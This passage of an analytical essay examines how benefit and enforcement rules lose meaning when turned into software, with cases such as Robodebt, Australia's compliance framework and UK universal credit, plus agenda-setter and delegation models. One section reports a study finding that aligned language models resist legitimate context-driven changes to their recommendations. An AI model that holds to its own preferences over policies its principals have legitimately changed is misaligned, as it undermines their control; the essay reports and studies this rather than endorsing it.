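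A better form would ask how many nights a week anyone else sleeps at the address, and the software could refer every answer between one and six to a person. That works because somebody foresaw the problem, but the form would miss a lodger in the garage if nobody had thought to ask about outbuildings. A list of warning signs is itself a set of written rules, so it has the same open texture as the rule it protects.

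It would also miss the grandmother, whose case is clear under the rule's wording. Schauer suggests that judges deal with such cases by taking a "peek" behind the rule. They follow the rule unless something about the case stands out, and only then ask whether there is a strong enough reason to depart from it. A caseworker who visits the house and meets the boy can do that. Software given only an age and a household size has no other facts to consider, and a fuller file helps only if something in the system can tell which facts matter. Recognising that a rule has two reasonable readings, or that it has misfired, takes much of the same judgement as deciding what to do about it. A language model might search a file for signs of doubt, but its own reading of the rule would then determine which cases people saw.

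Mistakes in identifying unclear claims also waste officials' time and leave some of those claims unreviewed. If a screening program caught 80% of the 10,000 unclear claims and wrongly flagged 5% of the 490,000 clear ones, officials would receive 8,000 unclear claims and 24,500 clear ones. About three-quarters of the claims they received would not have needed their review, while the other 2,000 unclear claims would go through without it. The ministry could catch more unclear claims by flagging more claims overall, but that would lengthen the queue, and an elderly applicant who waits until April for a decision has gone through the winter without the money.

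### Closing the gap with a default

The ministry could instead add a closing rule, such as "If in doubt, refuse", which fixes the result whenever the other rules don't. Schauer discusses a version for penalties, under which officials may punish someone only if the rules plainly authorise it. He thinks such rules greatly reduce discretion without abolishing it, because someone still has to judge whether the rule "plainly applies". In software, the designers have to turn that judgement into a test, for instance by refusing any applicant whose form records another person at the address for even one night a week.

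With a test like that, the software can always give an answer supplied by the rule-writers. But the test also decides who loses out when a claim is unclear. If the ministry refuses all 10,000 unclear claims, it saves up to £3 million, and the claimants who had a good case go unpaid. "If in doubt, pay" also settles every case, but puts the cost on taxpayers. Neither rule is neutral, and a parliament could reasonably prefer either.

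The people who write a scheme have to choose its closing rule, the rule for cases the other rules don't cover, because the program will contain one whether or not anyone enacts it. For example, a programmer may make a blank field count as "no" only to stop the program from crashing. Everyone who skipped the question then fails the test and loses £300, though no minister decided that they should. A closing rule preserves the authority of the people who wrote the scheme only if they know that it exists and have a fair idea of whom it will exclude.

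### The version that survives

The blank field shows how the people whom the law put in charge can lose authority without the system gaining it. Sometimes the authority moves to a designer, who picks a reading of "lives alone" and builds it in without asking anyone. In other cases nobody picks a reading, and the result depends on how the form and the code happen to fit together.

A narrower version of the argument therefore holds. People lose final authority over an unclear case when nobody entitled to decide it chose the result in advance and nobody entitled to reverse the result can find it in time to help the applicant. If parliament understood and approved a default, it chose the result in advance, even if no official ever opens the file. A working system of correction can also make up for a reading of the rules that nobody approved.

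How much authority a government loses in this way depends on the scheme. If a definition that parliament approved settles 6,000 of the 10,000 unclear heating claims, and officials decide another 3,000 that the software refers to them, the software pays or refuses the remaining 1,000 people based on an interpretation that nobody in authority chose. These people make up 0.2% of all applicants, and the ministry would have trouble finding them because the software recorded their claims as routine.

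## Who decides what a rule means when it is turned into software?

Enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour seems to require only software that compares a car's speed, measured by a sensor, with the limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at a 2013 conference on robotics and law, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether such a rule leaves a programmer anything to decide. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes the programmers as computer science students. Each wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

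The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor recorded 54, 56, 57, 54, 56 and 61, a program that treats every reading above 55 as an offence would issue four tickets. A program that counts an unbroken run of speeding as one offence would issue two, and a program that allows drivers a margin of five miles per hour would issue one. The researchers point out in *Four Academics Conduct an "Experiment in the Law as Algorithm"* (2013), an article about their work, that an officer with a speed gun cannot track a car continuously. Human enforcement had therefore never required anyone to say how long one offence lasts.

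The programmers also worked under different instructions. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another had to follow its intent, and a third received a software specification that had already been through legal review. The third group's programs still differed from one another, but less than the other groups' did. Whoever wrote the specification had already made some of the choices that would otherwise have fallen to the programmers.

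The experiment shows how many choices a single number can leave open. It can't show how often real agencies get such choices wrong, because students writing mock tickets have no supervisor to ask and no legal department to check their work.

### Do lawyers encode a statute the same way?

Perhaps the programmers differed because they lacked legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) instead had legally trained people separately convert selected provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into executable code over two weeks, then compared the results.

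Checking the code by hand and with software made the participants' versions more alike. But these checks mainly test whether coders followed the conventions of the programming language, and they cannot settle an ambiguity in the statute. Suppose a law offers a grant to "widows and pensioners with a disability". One coder requires a disability of both groups, and another only of pensioners. Both programs run without an error message but pay different people.

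Witt and colleagues therefore recommend a separate step they call legal alignment, in which legal experts compare the code with the meaning courts would give the statute. They accept that this step cannot resolve every difficulty in advance, because the facts are sometimes indeterminate. Agreement between coders does not guarantee that the code is correct, because their programs will also match if everyone on the team makes the same mistake about copyright law.

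### What rules as code can fix

Governments have tried to deal with some of these problems through "rules as code", which means publishing law in a form that a computer can execute, written alongside the legal text or from it. According to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, supporters once expected a fairly literal translation, but researchers now doubt that this works and are trying other ways to interpret the text.

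OpenFisca, an open-source system that began in France, holds tax and benefit rules as code and calculates what a household would owe or receive. Catala, a programming language that French computer scientists developed with lawyers, lets a programmer write each piece of code beside the legal provision it implements. Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and Catala code can follow the same order. If two exceptions apply to one case and nobody has said which takes priority, the program reports a conflict, whereas an ordinary program might apply whichever exception came first in the code.

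*Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, another programming language, which researchers used to formalise French tax law. M++ programs mirror the structure of the tax provisions, and computer scientists can prove mathematically that the programs are correct. That would be a big improvement on the Dutch child benefit software, whose rules are virtually untraceable.

These tools do find errors. When Catala's designers encoded French family benefits, they discovered a bug in the government's implementation. Writing code while a bill is still in draft could help even earlier, because a programmer who cannot tell which of two conditions applies can ask the drafters before the wording is final.

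A proof of correctness, however, only establishes that a program matches a formal description of the law, and somebody had to interpret the law to write that description. If a ministry encodes "lives alone" as "no other adult sleeps there more than three nights a week", a proof can confirm that the software counts nights properly, but not that parliament meant three. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the step from legal text to coded rules implicitly contains an explanation of the text. If an agency keeps a record of that explanation, a court or a minister can disagree with it.

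A legislature could go further and enact the code itself, which would make the ministry's reading of "lives alone" the law. The programmer's choice would then have parliament's authority, but most members would be voting on code they could not read.

When a statute lets an official choose, the code can mark where she must decide, but it cannot make the choice for her unless somebody replaces her discretion with a rule. It is therefore very important that whoever maintains the software notices when the law starts to require a choice.

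### When "must" became "may"

In Australia, nobody decided what the rules of the Targeted Compliance Framework meant when they were turned into software. The framework, which began in 2018, applies to unemployed people, who have to attend appointments, look for work and complete other tasks in return for income support. Someone who repeatedly misses these tasks without a valid reason collects demerit points and can eventually enter a "penalty zone". A third failure in that zone leads to cancellation, and the person loses four weeks of support.

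Until April 2022, the law stated that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment once she was satisfied that the failures were persistent and the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

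The software did not change. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the system immediately cancelled the payment, with no opportunity for the official to decide against it. Officials did not consider whether to cancel on their own initiative either. The error affected 964 people.

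An official was involved in each of these cases but answered only the first of the two questions now required by law. The software always gave the same answer to the second.

No one appears to have decided that "may" should keep working like "must". The employment department's policy team assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the implications of the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet and discuss it. The department replied that the bill was meant to give existing processes better legal support and would not change them. The Ombudsman found no record of further objections from Services Australia.

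The department had some basis for this, because the explanatory memorandum also reflected the belief that processes would stay the same. But parliament enacted a broad discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that cancelling payments without exercising it was contrary to law. The Ombudsman's opinion does not bind the department as a court ruling would. The department nevertheless accepted all the recommendations and began to review each cancellation and pay compensation.

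This is a serious problem for the argument that people stay in control because they can amend the rules. Parliament did amend the rule, in public, and for more than two years the amendment had no effect on the decisions it was supposed to change. The same Act required the head of the department to establish a framework of protections for people who use digital employment services. More than three years later, she had not done so.

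Rules as code might have helped here. A programmer encoding "may cancel" needs an input that determines whether to cancel, and will probably ask who provides it. But the department had decided that the system needed no changes, so no programmer had a reason to look at the amendment.

External lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after it learned of the risk.

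### Telling a bug from a wrong reading

The same system also had ordinary bugs. A bug is a mismatch between a program and the instructions its designers meant it to follow. In a failure of interpretation, the program follows its instructions, but the instructions misstate the law.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists five IT errors. Together, the first two kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. The repairs caused a third, which left people in the zone after a demerit had come off their record and led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth, present since 2018, put 88 people into the zone before officials had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations.

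The fifth is harder to classify. People had 28 days to get back in touch after the department told them to, but the software counted from the day they were notified of the original failure, so they lost two days. A programmer might have picked the wrong date field by accident. Or somebody might have read the law that way and written that reading into the specification, which the software then followed correctly. Without the original instructions, an auditor cannot easily tell which happened.

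The distinction matters because agencies look for the two kinds of error in different places. The department tested its software against "business rules", its statement of how the system should behave. Those tests can reveal a bug, but a program that correctly follows a mistaken business rule will pass them. Services Australia's quality-checking system looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff believed that the law supported automatic cancellation, so these cases would probably have passed.

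The department found all five IT errors itself, although the fourth went undetected for nearly six years. But it took outsiders reading the statute to find the unlawful cancellations. To catch a misreading of the law, an agency has to check the software against the law. The Ombudsman's guidance recommends doing so after each change and throughout the system's life.

Deloitte consultants reviewed the system in 2025 and found that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intention of the legislation. They could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

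### An average in place of a fact

Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme, began in 2015 and used tax records to look for people who had received too much income support. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When the agency had no better data, the scheme divided the income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's fortnightly earnings.

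Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. She earns $1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then nothing for 16, and claims benefits only while she has no work. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore treat her as having earned $500 in each of the 16 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income.

In a simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She received the full $600 for 16 fortnights in which she earned nothing, and she was entitled to all of it. If the calculation wrongly assumes she earned $500 in each of them, her entitlement drops to $400. It then shows an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $3,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

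The software did the division correctly and followed the method its designers had chosen, so this was not a bug. The legal question was not very hard either, since an annual average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard that lawyers in the social services department had warned officials in late 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The scheme went ahead anyway. Unlike in the Targeted Compliance Framework, where officials failed to notice that they had a legal question to answer, officials had noticed the question with Robodebt. The people who built and ran the scheme acted as if the answer were favourable, which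 better code would not have changed.

In a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. A caseworker who had to ask the casual worker for payslips might have discovered that she had no work in 16 of the fortnights. The automated scheme left the worker to prove this herself, sometimes years later.

### Two paydays in one month

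Two British courts interpreted the same sentence differently in a dispute about universal credit, a monthly benefit for people with low incomes, in or out of work. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that starts on the date of the claim, and a computer calculates the payment from the wages received in that period. Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations requires earned income "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period".

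Danielle Johnson, who served lunches at a school, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. She claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. She was paid on 28 February and 29 March 2018, both within the period that ended on 30 March, and received no wages in the next period.

This made her income erratic and also cost her money. She could earn £192 in each period before her benefit fell, and after that she lost 63p for every extra pound. With one wage in each of two periods, the deduction was £176.40 each time, or £352.80 in total. With both wages in one period, she could use the £192 allowance only once, so the deduction was £473.76 and she lost an extra £120.96. For someone with her dates, this happened four times in 2018, a loss of about £484, which fits her evidence that she was losing around £500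 a year.

Johnson and three other single mothers challenged the government, and the Divisional Court decided in 2019 that the department had misread the regulation. An amount can be "based on" the wages received without equalling them, so the department had to adjust the figure when the wages plainly belonged to another period.

In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected the Divisional Court's reading of the regulation, "with some reluctance". Claimants receive commissions, advances and lump sums as well as salaries, and the Divisional Court's reading gave no guidance on which of these needed an adjustment. Lady Justice Rose also relied on the scheme's purpose. Its designers intended a computer to calculate awards without an official evaluating what each payment was for, and she thought a court could take that into account when interpreting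 the regulation.

Software had therefore influenced the meaning of the law, as well as being shaped by it. Rose agreed that an agency cannot distort the wording of a regulation to suit its computer, but made the narrower point that the people who drafted this regulation had wanted automatic calculation from the start. Even so, the reasoning gives an advantage to a department that designs a scheme around automation, because the department can later argue that any reading which requires human judgement would defeat the purpose of the rules.

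The claimants still won, because the court held that the department's refusal to make an exception for them was irrational, which claimants in English law rarely manage to prove. The department argued that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that staff would otherwise need about an hour and a half to correct each case by hand. Possibly 85,000 people were affected, though the number was uncertain, so one round of corrections could have taken 127,500 hours. Rose did not accept that rebuilding the calculator and correcting cases by hand were the only options. It is easy to predict which paydays will fall on a weekend, and the department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer".

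She also looked for evidence that a minister had considered the problem and decided to accept it. The policy papers from 2011 and 2012 did not show that anyone had raised it with the minister. The department described its system as the product of deliberate choices, but it does not seem to have chosen this consequence deliberately.

On the court's reading, the program did what regulation 54 required when it produced the double counting, although Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, understandably attributes it to the design of the computer system. Comparing the software with the regulation would therefore have revealed no error. The fault lay in the regulation, and in the department's refusal to change it after learning how it affected people.

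New rules took effect on 16 November 2020. They allow the department to allocate one of the two wage payments to a different period where that gives a more accurate result, according to Osborne's *UC and 'double payment' of wages*. Past awards took longer to correct. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to remake them. Other claimants with awkward pay dates could not assume that they would win too, because Lord Justice Underhill had stressed in *Johnson* that the case depended on its own circumstances and did not affect the lawfulness of universal credit in general.

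### Can a form act as an unannounced rule?

Software can also affect how officials interpret a rule when they still make the decision themselves. In the United States, examiners who make the first decision on a Social Security disability claim have to use a program called eCAT, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool. It takes them through the five steps of the legal test on a series of screens and produces a standard document that explains the decision. The agency's inspector general, quoted in the blog post *eCAT Works?* (2011), described the program's purpose as documenting examiners' analysis and ensuring that they consider all relevant policies.

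Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that software an agency requires its examiners to use can amount to a rule that the agency never announced. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. If a statute permits several lines of reasoning and the software makes one of them impossible to record, examiners will stop using it without being told to. A judge who later reads the file sees only that the reasoning is missing and has no reason to suspect the software.

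His main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT. Without changing the regulation, the agency configured the program so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to determine a result. Rule 204.00 is one of the published rules that connect a claimant's capacity for work with a decision.

Whether that created a new rule depends on what examiners could lawfully do before. If the regulation already prohibited them from using Rule 204.00 in this way, the agency was only stopping a mistake, and the word "inadvertently" suggests that it saw the change that way. If some examiners could properly rely on Rule 204.00, the new version took away an option that the regulation gave them. Talbert does not establish which was the case, and he cites no court that has treated eCAT as a rule.

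He regards a case from immigration enforcement as stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a risk assessment program that could recommend releasing a detained person, until the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. One study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases. Officials there could no longer get a recommendation to release someone, whereas disability examiners using eCAT can still allow or refuse a claim.

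Talbert limits his proposal to software that officials must use in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, that restricts legally permissible reasoning across many cases, and that produces part of the record a court will review. An agency making a major change to such a system would have to consider whether the law on public rulemaking applied, but Talbert would not require public consultation for every new screen.

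Appeals weaken the argument somewhat for disability claims. A claimant who reaches an administrative law judge receives a new hearing, and the judge can use reasoning that the examiner had no way to enter. But if she accepts the first refusal, she never gets that chance, and the standard explanation in her file does not show that another line of reasoning was open.

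## How much control does a power of veto give?

A veto lets an official reject what software proposes but not write a different decision. No proposal takes effect without the official's approval, but refusing may leave a claimant unpaid or last year's budget in place. A proposal therefore only has to be slightly better than that fallback for a sensible official to approve it.

### A budget the minister can only accept or reject

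Suppose a minister wants to spend £40 million on home care next year. Software proposes a total, and she can only accept or reject it. If she rejects it, the law sets the budget at £10 million. The vendor earns a fee on every pound spent, so it built the software to push spending up. The minister cares only about how far the budget is from £40 million, so £30 million and £50 million are equally bad to her.

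The fallback is £30 million below the amount she wants, and a proposal of £70 million is £30 million above it. The proposal is no worse for her than the fallback, so she accepts. For any fallback r below 40, the highest proposal she will accept is 80 − r, which is as far above 40 as r is below it.

| Fallback (£ million) | Highest budget if she can only accept or reject | Budget if she can amend |
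|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 35 | 45 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |

In the last row, the fallback is £60 million, which is already more than she wants. She gets that amount if she refuses the proposal, and software built to push spending up will not propose less. If she could amend the proposal, she would change the figure to £40 million, whatever the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed this model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* for American communities that vote on local spending. They call whoever has the sole right to make proposals the agenda setter. A typical agenda setter is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the schools need the money. They proved that when the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the approved budget and can increase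 it.

This led Romer and Rosenthal to an odd prediction about Oregon, where the sum a school board could raise without a vote depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Other things being equal, districts that had spent little in 1916 should have been spending more some sixty years later, because their voters faced a worse fallback if they voted the budget down. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing a test of this when they published.

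They also imagined a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one. But if the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one that they all consider too expensive. A ministry whose caseworkers have left is in a similar position to these voters when a vendor offers it new benefits software.

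For the same reason, a threat to end a programme can strengthen the people who run it. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills that would make agencies justify the budgets of federal programmes from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might increase the agencies' power, because Congress would approve high spending rather than lose a programme it needed. They thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better in important areas. A law that switches off a child benefit system unless parliament renews it every five years may likewise give parliament less control than it seems to, because few members would vote to leave two million families unpaid over a disagreement about the software.

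Using last year's budget as the fallback avoids that sudden drop but can lock in an increase. If the fallback is £35 million this year, the minister accepts £45 million. Next year the fallback is £45 million, so the minister can no longer bring spending down by refusing a proposal.

The model assumes a single vote, a setter who knows exactly what voters will accept, and a setter who wants as much spending as possible. Relaxing the last assumption changes little. If the software aimed for £55 million, the minister would get £55 million whenever the fallback was £25 million or less. Repeated votes might matter more, since a minister who faces the same vendor every year could refuse once or twice to make it ask for less. Romer and Rosenthal went on to study uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

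A veto is even less useful to someone who wants more than the system offers. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), reports that US presidents can use the veto to hold spending down but not to raise it above what Congress prefers. Suppose a caseworker thinks a man needs 20 hours of home care a week, but the software proposes 12. If she refuses, he gets none until somebody assesses him again, so she will approve the 12. Many new claimants are in his position, because they receive nothing until someone approves an award.

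### Approving a case without knowing it

The power to amend would help that caseworker only because she already knows that the man needs 20 hours. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate look for a project to carry out, and each learns either everything about the possible projects or nothing. The boss picks the project she likes best if she is informed, and otherwise approves the subordinate's suggestion, because she might pick something worse herself. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

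Suppose the boss is a reviewer and the subordinate is a benefits system. She learns the merits of 10% of cases, and the system has an answer in 90%, equally often whether or not she knows the merits. She decides the 10% herself and relies on the system for the rest. The system therefore settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of all cases, and the remaining 9% get no decision. She has formal authority over every case but real authority over only 10%, even though this model lets her replace a result as well as refuse it.

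If an agency makes a million decisions a year and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing all of them takes about 167,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year each, the agency would need 104 full-time reviewers. With ten reviewers, it has time to review 96,000 cases properly, or about 10%. If those ten must sign off on all million, they have about 58 seconds for each.

Ten minutes is an assumption, and it may be generous for a newborn's child benefit and far too short for a disability claim. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors as an open research question. Another assumption in the model is that a reviewer who looks at a case understands it, and only experiments can show how often real reviewers do.

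The harm from the other 81% of cases depends on how closely the system's aims match the reviewer's, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. If the right decision is worth 100 points to her and the system's choice is worth 70 on average, her expected score is 66.7, with 10 points from the cases she decides and 56.7 from the cases she approves. If the agency doubles the share of cases she understands to 20%, the score rises to 70.4. If that share stays at 10% and the designers change the system's aims so that its choices are worth 90 on average, the score rises to 82.9. With these invented numbers, correcting the system's aims helps her much more than doubling the share of cases she understands.

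Deadlines weaken a reviewer further. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss investigates less and approves more readily when a decision is urgent. In their example the boss loses profit by waiting, but in a benefits office much of the harm falls on the claimant, who may get behind on the rent. Checking decisions afterwards avoids this delay, but staff then have to reverse the wrong ones. If a reversal costs £50 in staff time, an agency that counts only its own costs will correct a £100 mistake and leave a £20 one, even if the smaller mistake is obvious.

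An uninformed boss does not always have to approve a subordinate's proposal. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would harm her, she can refuse everything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. A reviewer could use the same tactic by refusing to sign any cancellation unless the file proves that the claimant received a warning. She would need evidence she could check, but she would not have to investigate the case herself. The tactic would work better for cancellations than for new awards, because payments continue while she refuses to sign a cancellation, whereas a claimant goes without if she refuses to sign an award.

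### Policy that moves after the law passes

In the cases so far, the person with the veto could use it before the decision took effect. Legislators often learn of a decision only afterwards. Suppose one chamber of a parliament wants to spend £40 million on home care and the other wants to spend £60 million. They compromise on a law that sets spending at £45 million. A year later, the system that runs the scheme is spending £58 million.

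The first chamber wants to restore the original figure of 45, but the second prefers 58, which is closer to the 60 it wanted. A bill to restore 45 needs the approval of both chambers, so it fails. The second chamber's veto now protects a departure from a law that it voted for.

McNollgast model this problem, usually called bureaucratic drift, using the US House, Senate and president. An agency that moves away from the law needs to satisfy only one of the players who can block a correction. In the example, the system can deliver anything from 40 to 60 without risking new legislation, because any change would make one chamber worse off. At 70 both chambers would want a cut, but the second would still reject anything below 50, so they could not pass a bill that returned the amount to 45.

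In their account, principals such as legislators lose control when the agent can act without their informed consent, its aims differ from theirs, and they cannot easily reverse its action. A court can remove the last condition. If a judge holds that the law requires 45 and orders the agency to comply, neither chamber has to vote. The figure then stays at 45 because the chambers still disagree about which way to move it.

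For this to work, the law has to specify 45, or something equally definite. A judge can do much less with "a reasonable level of care". Somebody also has to bring the case. McNollgast compare this to a fire alarm, because legislators wait for complaints instead of monitoring the agency themselves. Suppose a charity for older people wants exactly 45 and considers a lawsuit as bad as a departure of 6. The charity will not sue over 51, so the system can deliver 51 without challenge. A single claimant who has lost a £300 grant has even less reason to pay a lawyer. In their 1987 article on administrative procedures, as quoted by the study-notes site Wikisum, McNollgast list it as an advantage that constituents and courts bear some of the costs of enforcement, though this may be an advantage only for politicians.

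The alarm is also no use if claimants cannot tell that the system has departed from the law. Even when an agency knows, it may respond slowly. Australia's employment department, for example, took almost ten months to pause unlawful cancellations.

Legislators can do more if they act before the system changes. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) describes an agency's structure and procedures as an advance agreement between legislators and the president that limits later opportunism by any of them. For example, if the agency has to invite public comments before it moves from 45 to 58, the policy stays at 45 in the meantime, and anyone who blocks the change keeps it there. Congress once went further and let both chambers, or sometimes just one, veto an agency's proposal, until the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision ended the practice. With a one-chamber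 veto, the first chamber could have stopped the move to 58 on its own. That would have given it a lot of control, because a veto would have left the law as enacted in place. Once the system is delivering 58, refusing to pass new legislation leaves it there.

A government that wants more control over a system may therefore do better to improve something other than the right of refusal. Raising the minister's fallback from zero to £35 million lowers the highest budget she would accept from £80 million to £45 million, and giving her the power to amend lowers it to £40 million. If the benefits reviewer understood half the cases instead of a tenth, the system would settle 45% of them rather than 81%, but at ten minutes a case the agency would need about 52 reviewers.

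### What changes when the proposer is software

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classic theories of delegation, including Aghion and Tirole's, largely predate modern AI and do not consider an adaptive AI model as a decision-maker. Much of their logic still applies, because it doesn't require the system to want anything. If the proposals lean upwards, the minister ends up with too high a budget, whether the cause is a superintendent who believes in his schools or a vendor who chose an objective that rewards spending. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that most current AI agents probably have no hidden agenda, but warns that they may still behave in ways nobody intended.

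The agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model also knows the most that voters will accept and proposes exactly that. Ordinary benefits software makes no such calculation. If its formula produces 55 and the fallback is 10, the minister gets 55, not the limit of 70. If it produces 75, she refuses and gets 10. With such software, 80 − r is the most she will accept, and the actual result may be lower. However, a vendor that tracks refusals could move its product closer to the limit, and a system that learns from past approvals might reach it without anyone planning it.

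Aghion and Tirole's case for light supervision applies less well to software. In their model, a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so they conclude that a firm should always keep its bosses somewhat overloaded. Software does the same work on a claim however often reviewers overrule it, so an agency cannot use this argument to justify a shortage of reviewers. A human subordinate may also have a motive to keep the boss uninformed, if an informed boss would choose differently. Software has no such motive, but its vendor may well have one.

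Officials also respond to threats in a way that software cannot. According to McNollgast, they stay close to what Congress wants partly because they fear hostile hearings and budget cuts. With software, such threats affect only the people who design, sell or manage it, and the threats work only if those people know what it is doing. In McNollgast's account, principals lose control when an agent's aims differ from theirs, but Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework departed from the law because people failed to update it, and nobody seems to have wanted the result.

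An agency that rents a language model has only limited power to amend how it behaves. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, an economist's study from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation delegates judgement to a model whose vendor has already limited what it will recommend. The organisation can rewrite its own instructions and procedures but cannot undo the vendor's alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty.

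Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. In 20 two-option scenarios, he changed the context to give the model a legitimate reason to switch its recommendation. The aligned Llama was much less able to switch than the earlier version, and the leading commercial models were about as rigid as the aligned Llama or more so. He also calculated how far a model's behaviour has to move before it stops favouring an option. On a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, a model that recommends the option 99% of the time has to move about three times as far as one that recommends it 90% of the time.

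The experiment tested business decisions, so it does not show how the models would handle a benefit claim. Park also did not study organisations that run and align their own models. The experiment does suggest that a model could resist part of a policy change even when a minister has full legal power to make it. The minister's staff could correct individual results by hand, but each correction would take ten minutes or more.

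Even when reviewers have the time and power to change results, the minister may still lack control. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the policy-maker who chooses an algorithm from the official who makes the final decision in each case. If officials can change any result, the policy-maker has no control over what the scheme achieves. Limiting the number of changes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a minister wants women to get 500 of 1,000 training places for unemployed people. She chooses software that allocates places accordingly, but officials may reassign 100 of them. If they move 100 places from women to men, women get 400. To guarantee women 500, she would have to choose software that gives them 600. Officials could cause this shortfall without opposing her policy, if they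 don't know about the target and give each place to whoever seems most likely to find a job.

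## Do human reviewers correct the system's mistakes?

Letting officials change a system's results makes those results more accurate only if the officials correct more mistakes than they add. Studies of child-welfare screeners, caseworkers, doctors and bankers have had mixed results.

### Forty-one policies and two objections

Legislators tend to assume that a person will notice when software gets a case wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight, and finds that they rarely cite evidence that it works. An earlier version (2021) sorts the documents into three groups. Twenty are laws and bills that restrict decisions software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely.

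Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on purely automated decisions by adding an official who signs everything. An official with real discretion may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. She may also reject good advice, because people are poor at judging which of an algorithm's answers are wrong. A right to ask for human review afterwards helps only claimants who know about it and can wait.

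His second claim is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed judges to consult risk scores when sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania similarly defended software that scores reports of child abuse by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own judgement. If officials cannot tell a bad score from a good one, these assurances are worth little, and low-ranking officials may take the blame for a tool that somebody else chose.

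The second claim depends on the first. If Allegheny County's workers did catch bad scores, the county was justified in saying so. A fault in the county's software later let researchers check whether they had.

### A glitch in Allegheny County

When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records such as past welfare contact and criminal cases. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

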